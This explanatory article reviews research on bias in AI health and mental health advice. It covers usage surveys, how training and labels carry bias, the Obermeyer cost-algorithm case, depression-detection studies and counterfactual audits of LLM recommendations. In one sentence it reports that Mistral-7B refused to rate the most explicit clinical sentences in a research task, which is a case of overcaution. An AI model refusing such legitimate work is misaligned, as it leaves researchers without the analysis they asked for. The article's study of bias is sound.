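# Bias in AI Advice on Health and Mental Health

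## AI health advice and what counts as bias in it

AI health advice is guidance about symptoms, treatment or distress that an AI system gives to a patient, a relative or a clinician. Most of it now comes from large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The advice is biased if its content or quality differs systematically between groups of people in ways that their medical needs do not justify. Doctors have long treated some groups of patients differently from others, and LLMs learn partly from what doctors and patients have written, so researchers test whether AI advice repeats those differences.

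### Who asks, and what they use

Most people who ask an AI system about health seem to use an ordinary chatbot. By July 2026, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put the figure in January at about 200 million, or one in four of some 800 million regular users.

Those are a company's counts of its own product, but independent surveys in the United States also show heavy use. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. The survey found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing a symptom, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Skewed advice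 could probably do the most damage in these two uses. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, found in May 2026 that 29% of adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

Fewer people ask AI about mental health than about health in general, and the groups who ask differ somewhat. In a poll from February and March, KFF (2026) found that 16% of adults had asked an AI tool about their mental health in the past year. The share was 28% among adults under 30, and 30% among the uninsured against 14% among the insured. Black adults (21%) and Hispanic adults (19%) had done so more often than White adults (12%). In the Pew survey, by contrast, upper-income adults were more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots for health in general (48% against 28%). In the KFF poll, only 42% of those who had asked about their mental health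 later followed up with a mental health professional, while 58% of those who had asked about a physical problem saw a doctor or other provider. So the people who rely on a chatbot in distress include many with poor access to care, and more than half of those who ask about their mental health have no professional's opinion to compare with the answer.

Adolescents are even less likely to have someone check the advice. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and that 63.3% of those had told nobody. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reports that 13.1% had sought such advice in the same team's survey from February and March 2025, which was similar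 but worded slightly differently.

These figures need care because, as Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curbside Chatbots*, most surveys count everything from a crisis conversation to companionship or a search for a local clinic as "using AI for mental health." Estimates from other countries are higher, at about 37% of adults in the United Kingdom and 28% of community members in an Australian study. But robust data do not yet exist, according to the policy brief that collects these estimates, *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, and sampling and wording may explain as much of the gap from KFF's 16% as geography does. Even a small share of users can be a large number of people. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users,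 or 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Companies have also built products specifically for health. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, where users can connect their medical records, to a limited group in January 2026 and began a general US launch on July 23. During the trial, OpenAI found that people with access still held more than 70% of their health conversations outside ChatGPT Health, and it changed the design so that any chat can draw on connected records. Therapy apps form a smaller market. Golden and Aboujaoude list Ebb, from the meditation company Headspace, and Ash, from Slingshot AI, among the products that run on LLMs. Woebot, which pioneered the field, relied on scripted conversations and closed in 2025. Entertainment sites also offer therapist characters. One on the role-play site Character.ai, called "Licensed CBT Therapist",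 has reportedly had nearly 20 million chats.

Clinicians also use AI tools, so bias can reach patients who have never used a chatbot themselves. These tools include OpenEvidence, a chatbot for medical questions, and a free version of ChatGPT for physicians, nurse practitioners and pharmacists (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*). In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians said they use at least one AI application in their practice. (The 81% often quoted in news reports includes the 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offers.) Much of this use is paperwork. The most common application is summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% use AI to assist with diagnosis.

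### How a language model produces advice

Developers build an LLM in two main stages. In the first, the model processes an enormous amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word. After each prediction, a training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable. This procedure doesn't separate medical knowledge from medical habit, so the model learns both. If written accounts of one group's pain end in a prescription for paracetamol more often than accounts of another group's pain, the model becomes more likely to predict that prescription for the first group.

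The second stage is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples or preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions politely and refuses some requests. It can also suppress a prejudice from the first stage if the people comparing answers notice it. A prejudice is hard to notice in a single pair, because an answer that recommends paracetamol may look sensible until someone compares it with the answers other patients got.

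A prompt is all the text that the model receives before it answers. It includes the user's question, any hidden instructions from the company, earlier messages in the conversation and, in products like ChatGPT Health, parts of the user's records. Any of this text can contain an identity cue, which is a signal of the person's group, such as a plain statement ("I am a 45-year-old Black woman"), a first name or a phrase in dialect. The model's wording is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce different advice on different occasions.

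### Three things that go by the name of bias

The simplest kind to define is different advice for the same need. Take a set of vignettes, short written patient cases, and let f(case, group) stand for the model's advice on a case when the patient belongs to a given group, scored as a number. The score might be 1 for "go to hospital now" and 0 for anything less urgent. Since answers vary from run to run, a tester repeats each prompt and uses the average score. The bias between group A and group B is then

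average over all cases of [ f(case, A) − f(case, B) ].

The tester changes only the group and leaves every other word of the case alone, so the medical need stays the same unless the group itself alters it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester runs four cases ten times for each group:

| Case | Group A: runs that advise hospital | Group B: runs that advise hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
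| Fever with a stiff neck | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Deep cut that keeps bleeding | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +0.2 |
| Painful, swollen calf | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | +0.2 |
| Mild ankle sprain | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.4, so the average over four cases is 0.1. The model sends patients from group A to hospital 10 percentage points more often than patients from group B with the same complaints. An average can also hide differences that cancel each other out. If the model had sent group B to hospital with the sprain in 5 runs out of 10, the difference in that row would be −0.4 and the average would be zero. Yet group B would go to hospital needlessly with sprains and stay at home too often with what might be a blood clot. A careful tester therefore also looks at the individual cases and counts how often the advice changes at all.

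Giving some groups worse advice is a separate problem, which can arise even when a model treats everyone alike. Textbooks often describe an inflamed rash as red. On dark skin the same rash may look purple or brown, so a patient who describes it accurately may get a poorer answer from a model that has learned the textbook description. Swapping the patient's race in a fixed vignette would not reveal this, because the rash would still be described as red. The tester has to start with realistic cases for each group, score each answer for quality and compare the groups' average scores. Scoring requires an agreed right answer, which does not always exist in medicine. Flathers and colleagues audited the mental health recommendations of 41 models without an answer key, because experts often disagree about the right response to the same person.

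Finally, stigma means negative attitudes towards people because they have a condition or belong to a group. The comparison is usually between people with different conditions, such as schizophrenia and depression. Golden and Aboujaoude cite work by Moore and colleagues in which widely used LLMs gave answers that stigmatised several psychiatric conditions, most strongly alcohol dependence and schizophrenia. A stigmatising answer can name the correct treatment and still do harm by implying that the person is dangerous or to blame. Stigma becomes bias in the stricter sense when it changes the advice, as when a model rates chest pain as less serious because the patient mentions drinking.

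### When a difference is justified

Good doctors adjust their advice to the patient. They steer patients away from ibuprofen in later pregnancy and order a pregnancy test for abdominal pain when pregnancy is possible. They worry more about chest pain at 70 than at 20. Sickle cell disease is more common in people of African descent, so the same bone pain can reasonably prompt different questions. The formula above gives a raw difference, and only the part not explained by differences in medical need is bias. If clinicians agreed that group A's higher risk of clots warranted 5 of the 10 percentage points in the example, the other 5 would be bias.

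Knowledge of who is at risk often comes from records of who was diagnosed, which is a problem when some groups are underdiagnosed. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) describe this problem for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*. Studies typically report between 1.6 and 2 male patients for every female patient. But clinicians also tend to miss ADHD in girls and women or recognise it late, partly because girls and women more often present with inattention than with the more visible hyperactivity. In recent samples of adults, men's and women's symptoms are much more similar. Some of the recorded gap may therefore reflect referral and diagnostic habits, but nobody knows how much.

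Suppose a model has to guess people's sex from descriptions of ADHD symptoms, and it guesses "man" two times out of three. It is exactly right if the baseline is a recorded ratio of two men to one woman, but it leans towards men by about 17 percentage points if the baseline is an even split. An even split isn't neutral either, because if ADHD really is more common in men, a model that matches it will suggest the diagnosis to too many women or too few men. Instead of using an even split, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the proportions in a sample of 2,257 adults with ADHD. They call this baseline a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true rates. That caution is right, because women whose ADHD no clinician recognised would probably be missing from the sample too.

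### Where bias comes from

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan build on Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), who identified three sources of bias in computer systems. Pre-existing bias enters a system from social institutions, practices and attitudes. Technical bias comes from the constraints and choices of the people who build the system, such as using past spending as a measure of illness in an algorithm that picked patients for extra care. Emergent bias appears in use, when the setting or the users differ from those the designers had in mind. A model that handles tidy exam questions well may do worse with a frightened person's account. If some groups' accounts differ more from exam questions than others' do, those groups bear more of the errors. The errors can be serious, and Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported an independent test in which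 ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, rating them as less urgent than they were.

The best-documented pre-existing bias that a medical LLM could absorb concerns pain. No blood test or scan measures pain, so a clinician has to interpret what the patient says and does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews the evidence on human clinicians. In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less pain treatment than White patients in emergency departments, after operations, in cancer care and for chronic pain. Emergency departments began to prescribe more opioids after quality campaigns in the late 1990s, yet White patients remained more likely than others to get them. Opioids can cause dependence, so the higher prescribing rate was not necessarily the better one, but the difference between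 the groups is a disparity either way.

One likely mechanism is false belief. Hoffman and colleagues (2016, summarised by Young and Matthews) asked White medical students and residents about supposed biological differences between Black and White people. Half endorsed at least some false statements, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower and made less accurate treatment recommendations. These beliefs matter for LLMs because people write them down in old textbooks, on web forums and sometimes in patients' notes.

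The evidence on sex is less consistent. In one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 60% of women and 67% of men received a painkiller, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, and the women waited longer. In an experiment with simulated patients who had low back pain, only female clinicians gave women higher ratings than men for antidepressants and mental health referral. Young and Matthews conclude that the evidence on race, unlike the evidence on sex, gives a clear direction in which to look for bias in a model.

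The best-known racial disparity in psychiatry is in the diagnosis of schizophrenia. American clinicians have for decades diagnosed it more often in Black patients than in White patients, and most published estimates of the ratio are between about two and four to one. This seems to be partly because clinicians give less weight to mood symptoms in Black patients, and so diagnose schizophrenia where another clinician might diagnose severe depression or bipolar disorder. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap reflects real differences in illness, for example from greater exposure to poverty and discrimination. This leaves a tester with the same problem as with ADHD, but the stakes are higher because a wrong diagnosis of schizophrenia can mean years on the wrong drugs. A model that learned the ratio from clinical records would look accurate when checked against those records.

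## How records and training choices carry bias into a model

Medical records show what care people received, so a model trained on them learns who gets which care. The quantity a model learns to predict is called its label. A hospital's risk score might predict next year's medical bills, while an LLM predicts the next fragment of text. If the label partly reflects how the health system treats a group, a model can predict it accurately and still be biased. Bias can also enter when the data include too few examples from a group, clinicians describe some patients more harshly, old errors stay in print, or the people who rate a model's answers favour certain kinds of advice. The best evidence concerns the label, and it comes from a system much simpler than a chatbot.

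### A label that measures cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes for patients with complex needs, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to pick the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and it asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

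The main test compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients' illnesses were also more severe at any given score. For example, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. A blood sugar gap of that size implies a difference of about 30% in mortality.

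The algorithm did not use race. Its inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, and its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Judged by that label, it treated the two groups almost equally. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had lower bills for surgery and specialists, and higher ones for emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and doctors' own attitudes as causes, but they could not separate these with their data.

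Routine checks would probably have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a paper on how researchers turn concepts into data, argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Cost is a good measure of how much care people use, but it is a poor proxy for how much they need when some of them struggle to get care.

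More data would not have helped, as an invented example shows. Suppose a programme admits every patient with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. Patients with good access to care cost $1,000 a year for each chronic condition, while those with poor access cost $700 because they see fewer specialists. The model can use last year's claims to distinguish the two groups, and it predicts each group's average cost perfectly.

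| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost with good access | Admitted? | Predicted cost with poor access | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $7,000 | No | $4,900 | No |
| 8 | $8,000 | Yes | $5,600 | No |
| 11 | $11,000 | Yes | $7,700 | No |
| 12 | $12,000 | Yes | $8,400 | Yes |

A patient with good access qualifies with 8 conditions, while a patient with poor access needs 12 (8,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 11.4, rounded up).

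Suppose the developers decide that the poor-access group is too small and collect more of its records. Say the bills of patients with 11 conditions have a standard deviation of $3,000. The typical error in their estimated average bill is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, which is $300 for 100 patients and $30 for 10,000. The extra records make the estimate more precise, but it is still $7,700, so the patient with 11 conditions is still not admitted. (If the model could not distinguish the groups, the extra records would lower its estimate of the cost per condition for everyone, and patients with good access would also need more conditions to qualify.) Changing the label solves the problem without more records. If the model predicts the number of conditions and the programme admits anyone with 8 or more, both groups face the same threshold.

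Obermeyer and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment, training three new models in the same way on the same patients and changing only the label. In the model that predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients above the 97th percentile were Black. The share rose to 21.0% when the label was avoidable cost, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and to 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The patients picked by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those picked by the total-cost model, which might matter to a hospital that mainly wants to save money.

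The paper's most quoted figure is larger and comes from a simulation. It replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the group above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illness that year, which a real algorithm would have to predict, so a better label alone would probably achieve less.

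Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health.

### What happened after 2019

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This was a test on stored data, and Obermeyer and colleagues only hoped that the manufacturer would build the change into a later version. The 84% therefore measures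 how much fairer the scores became, not an improvement in the care that Black patients received.

In 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, about the algorithm, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI. The researchers offered other organisations free help removing bias from their algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, a publication of NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

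Other researchers have since used the case to test ways of finding a bad label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method, AEquity, which its developers tried on the same three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. They report that a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the label that minimised bias. If that holds elsewhere, a developer could check a label before paying for a full dataset.

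Few studies measure how algorithms affect disparities. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a systematic review, screened 11,500 citations and found 58 eligible studies. Only 17 examined how algorithms affected disparities, and the other 41 dealt solely with ways to reduce bias.

### Too few examples of a group

Under-representation can bias a model even when the labels are good. Training usually reduces the average error over all patients, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose a dataset holds 950 patients from group A and 50 from group B, and a change to the model cuts the error rate by 1 percentage point in group A but raises it by 10 points in group B. The change prevents 9.5 errors in group A and causes 5 in group B. The total falls by 4.5, so training moves the model towards this change even though group B is much worse off.

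Heart-risk calculators show the effect in ordinary medicine. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports that the Framingham Heart Study's risk score worked well for White people of European descent but overestimated risk in some other populations. SCORE2, a European calculator, adjusts its predictions to the average risk in each of four regions. A regional average can hide a group's different risk, just as a small sample can, and Dutch analyses found that SCORE2 performs worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

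One remedy is to collect more examples, which is one purpose of the standards for diverse datasets, but a mental health study suggests that equal numbers may not be enough. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 American Facebook users, half of them Black and half White, and matched the two groups by age and gender. The participants filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and shared their status updates.

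Psychologists have long known that people with depression tend to say "I", "me" and "my" more often. In this sample, that was true only of White participants. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but their use did not rise with depression. Five of the 23 negative topics that the researchers linked to depression, including worthlessness and self-criticism, also correlated with its severity in White participants but not in Black participants.

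The team then trained separate models on each group's posts, using similar amounts of text, and tested each model on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported depression, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

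Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a model accounts for. At best, that share is about 15% for White participants, which is modest, and under 2% for Black participants. Training on Black participants' own posts made no difference to their results, so the problem doesn't look like a simple shortage of Black users in the data. The word counts and topics the models used seem to carry little information about depression in Black users' posts.

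Rai and colleagues offered two explanations. Depression may not show in Black Americans' language, or it may show in features the researchers did not measure, such as tone of voice. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, pointed out that neither explains why the model trained on Black participants' posts did better on White participants than on Black ones, when models normally do best on people like those they learned from. Wang also noted that the paper did not report the sizes of the training and test sets, and that the team used BERT, an older language model, without fine-tuning it for the task. One possible explanation for the better results on White participants is that their posts contain a stronger signal of depression, which even a poorly matched model can partly detect.

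De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, attributed the apparent lack of markers to the setting. Facebook posts are public, and people who expect prejudice have more reason to keep their distress for private conversations. This objection is probably the more important one for AI advice, because talking to a chatbot is much more like a private conversation than a Facebook post.

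*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) is a follow-up on private speech that used transcripts of 189 clinical interviews from the DAIC-WOZ dataset. The dataset includes 21 White, 9 African American and only 3 Hispanic participants with depression. A fine-tuned model of an older type detected depression about 71 percentage points less often in Hispanic participants than in White participants, and about 25 points less often in African American participants. Each of the three Hispanic participants accounts for a third of their group's detection rate, so the 71-point gap is a warning sign but a very unreliable estimate. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did better overall and especially for Hispanic participants, but racial gaps remained. Giving it extra examples or instructing it to treat everyone equally did not reliably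 reduce them.

Much of the field relies on the same thin sample. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a review of depression screening, includes a table of ten studies. Five used DAIC-WOZ or its extended version, and only four checked their results on data from a different source. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a later study of young adults' life stories, still refers to "emerging evidence" of a racial difference in depression language, and that caution seems fair.

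### Harsher wording in clinical notes

Doctors' notes can carry bias into a model in two ways. The recorded diagnosis can serve as a training label, and the model can learn from the surrounding sentences how doctors write about different patients. The racial gap in schizophrenia diagnoses can enter a model in both ways.

*Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2025) studied the first emergency psychiatric notes of 29,005 patients at a large medical centre between 2012 and 2023. All had a diagnosis of anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression, a trauma-related disorder or a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder. By the study's counts, 36% of the Black patients and 21% of the White patients had a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis.

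The researchers prompted Mistral-7B, a small open-weight LLM, to take the patient's perspective and rate each sentence in a note as negative, neutral or positive. On average, it rated 28% of the sentences in a note as negative for patients with a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis and 22% for other patients. Negative sentences made up a larger share of Black patients' notes because those notes were shorter, not because they contained more negative sentences.

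Two statistical models then predicted who received the diagnosis, both adjusting for age, sex, neighbourhood income and any history of trauma or substance use. In the model that left out the negative share, Black patients had higher odds of the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.10). That difference was no longer statistically significant in the model that included the negative share, which was the strongest predictor. A high negative share also raised the odds more for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients.

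The study can't show that biased wording explains the racial gap. The second model lets the effect of negative wording vary by race, so its figure for race applies only to patients at one level of negative wording. The gap may persist at other levels. Adding the negative share also barely improved the model's fit, from 0.19 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The labels were imperfect too, since human reviewers agreed with 78% of Mistral's negative ratings in a check of 90 sentences.

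The bigger difficulty is severity, because a psychiatrist who writes that a patient is shouting at strangers may be describing a symptom accurately, and patients with psychosis have more such symptoms. Valentine and colleagues reply that Mistral refused to rate the most explicit sentences, so the worst symptoms probably weren't counted. But fewer than 1% of sentences lacked a rating at first, which is too few to remove the effect of severity. A stronger test would compare patients with the same symptoms, which the researchers propose extracting from the notes.

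The study measured a link between doctors' words and their diagnoses, but it did not train a model on the notes and examine its advice. The claim that such a model's advice would reflect this link is therefore an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a model that learns to continue such notes has to learn which words and diagnoses go together. Notes can also influence a finished model when a clinician pastes them into a prompt, but that depends on how people use the model, not on its training.

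### Old claims and raters' preferences

Researchers have to infer much more about how bias enters a commercial LLM. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the bias because they had the algorithm's inputs, its label and the patients' outcomes. Without these, they wrote, researchers "can only guess as to the actual mechanisms". Companies do not publish the full training text of their commercial models. Even an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, usually comes without its training text.

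Outdated medical claims are a likely source of bias. Until 2021, for example, a standard American formula for kidney function gave Black patients a higher score than other patients of the same age and sex with the same blood test result. A higher score means healthier kidneys, so the formula could delay a referral or a place on the transplant list. Kidney specialists then adopted a version without race, but textbooks, articles and web pages containing the old formula still exist.

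Training a model to predict the next word does not inherently favor the newer version of a formula. Suppose that 80 of 100 passages give the old formula and 20 give the new one. A model that has learned only to match this text will produce the old formula about 80% of the time, unless the context points to the new one, for instance by mentioning the year. Testers can show that a chatbot repeats a race-based claim, but they cannot tell from its answers alone which text it learned the claim from. To establish the cause, a developer would have to remove the old passages, retrain the model and compare the answers.

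Raters' preferences enter during fine-tuning. Their choice between two answers is a label too, and a proxy: it records which answer they liked, while the patient needs the answer that is medically right. A common method gives every answer a score s and fits the scores so that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

Developers then adjust the model to produce answers with higher scores.

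Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone writes that they have felt low for weeks. Answer A recommends a private therapist, and answer B lists free local services. Of 100 raters, 90 have health insurance, and 70% of them prefer A. The other 10 are uninsured, and only 20% of them prefer A. A is therefore chosen by 63 + 2 = 65 raters, and its score is about 0.62 higher than B's. If all the raters had been uninsured, B's score would have been about 1.39 higher than A's. The finished model leans towards A for everyone who does not mention insurance, although KFF found that uninsured people are more likely to ask.

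Adding raters from the same mix would leave the result at 65%, just as adding bills left the estimate at $7,700 in the cost example. A developer could change the mix, score each group's preferences separately, or ask clinicians to judge whether the advice suits the patient's circumstances. Outsiders can't tell how large the effect is in any commercial chatbot unless the company releases the raters' backgrounds along with their individual choices.

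## Medical advice when only the patient's identity changes

Outsiders cannot inspect the training of a commercial LLM, but they can test its advice. They usually do this with a counterfactual audit, changing only the patient's identity in a case and comparing the answers. Audits since 2023 have found that many models change their advice, but the direction of the change varies by model and field of medicine, so the audits do not show that AI consistently undertreats minorities.

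### Race myths and stereotyped patients

Early tests looked mostly at what models had learned about race and sex. Omiye and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four commercial LLMs nine questions about race and the body, five times each. According to Young and Matthews's summary, every model repeated some debunked claims and answered inconsistently when asked the same question again. The errors included false racial differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds. With only 45 answers per model, the test could show that the models had learned such claims, but not how often patients would encounter them or whether they would affect the advice a model gave.

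In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4*, Zack and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on tasks closer to medical practice. They had it write teaching cases, diagnose patients, plan their care and judge them on matters such as honesty. The clearest result came from the teaching cases. When asked for a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that mostly affects the lungs, GPT-4 described a Black patient 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time, according to *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025). Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans than in White Americans, but many patients are White.

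The evidence on advice was more mixed. GPT-4's care plans recommended expensive procedures at different rates for different groups. But when Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) adapted the tests in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, they found no persistent bias against any one group in GPT-4's diagnoses and no significant difference by race in its referrals.

Models that reason at length before answering did no better on the teaching cases. Sorich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated that part of the test with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. Each model wrote 1,000 cases for each of 18 conditions. The researchers calculated the error for each group by subtracting its real share of American patients from its share of the invented cases. For example, if 60% of a model's HIV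 patients were Black and the real figure was 40%, the error would be +20 percentage points.

For Black patients, the median error across the 18 conditions was +44 points in o3-mini and +31 in DeepSeek-R1, compared with +15 in the published results for GPT-4. The error for at least one racial group exceeded 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and in 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models exaggerated the share of whichever sex was already in the majority. In a small sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the model chose the patient's race on the grounds that a disease was "more prevalent in" a group, without using percentages. Sorich and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may therefore strengthen a stereotype. They did not rerun GPT-4 with the same prompts, so the increase in error relative to GPT-4 is less certain than the errors themselves.

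A skewed set of invented patients is also weaker evidence of biased advice than it looks. Suppose a model has correctly learned that 60% of people with some condition are women. If a tester asks it for a patient a hundred times, it may still describe a woman nearly every time, because a woman is the likelier answer each time. Students who learned from those cases would get a distorted picture of the disease, but only a test of the model's advice can show how it would treat a man with the condition.

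### The largest test of advice

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine models' medical recommendations changed with the patient's identity. They used 1,000 emergency department cases, 500 from real patients and 500 synthetic, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*. Each case had a control version that left out the patient's background and 31 versions that added an identity, such as a race, an income level, homelessness, or a sexual orientation or gender identity. The models made recommendations on how urgent the case was, which tests and treatment to give, and whether the patient needed a mental health evaluation. They produced more than 1.7 million outputs, or about six from each model for each version of each case.

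All nine models changed some of their recommendations when the patient's identity changed. They more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Income mainly affected testing. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution. Open-weight and proprietary models showed the same patterns.

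The researchers compared the advice with the control version and with physicians' judgement. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the differences between groups did not match what doctors would recommend, which makes them harder to defend as good medicine. The comparison doesn't show that doctors treat these groups more evenly in practice, and the records on pain treatment suggest that they often do not.

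The paper's best-known figure is that the models recommended a mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups "approximately six to seven times more often than clinically indicated", as quoted in Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People*. The comparison is therefore with what the patient's condition called for, not with the rate for other patients.

A comparison with the control version could give a much smaller figure. In an invented example, doctors would order a mental health assessment for 2 patients in 100. A model recommends one for 8 in 100 when the prompt leaves out the patient's background, and for 13 in 100 when the prompt adds that the patient is gay. The model refers gay patients 6.5 times as often as clinically indicated (13 ÷ 2), but only about 1.6 times as often as the same patients without the label (13 ÷ 8). The 1.6 measures the effect of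 identity, and the rest is a general tendency to refer too many people, which would be a fault but not a bias between groups. Readers cannot tell from the six-to-seven figure alone how much of the excess is due to identity.

Mount Sinai describes the study as a snapshot of the models at one time. The same group and others have since run similar tests on newer models and in other fields, with less uniform results.

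### Bowel complaints and dizziness

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 clinic cases written by OpenAI's o1 and checked by two senior gastroenterologists. The models answered four questions about each case in a control version and in 33 versions that gave the patient an identity. The clearest differences were in referral to mental health care. Compared with the control, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients, 1.50 times for Black transgender women and 1.49 times for low-income patients.

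An odds ratio compares odds, though it is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. If a model refers 20% of control patients, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.63 gives odds of about 0.41, which correspond to a referral rate of 29%. This increase is substantial, but far less than six- or sevenfold.

Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, found the opposite. They used 100 synthetic emergency cases, again with a control and 33 identities, and asked 12 models five questions, ten times each. The models recommended mental health referral less often for Black transgender women (by 12.2 percentage points), Black homeless patients (9.1 points) and homeless patients in general (7.7 points). They also recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients, whereas in the study by Omar and colleagues,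 high-income patients got more.

Nobody has established why the direction reversed. The two tests used different models and different complaints, so either difference could be responsible. A team could separate their effects by running the same models on both sets of cases. In both tests, identity affected mental health referral more than the other decisions.

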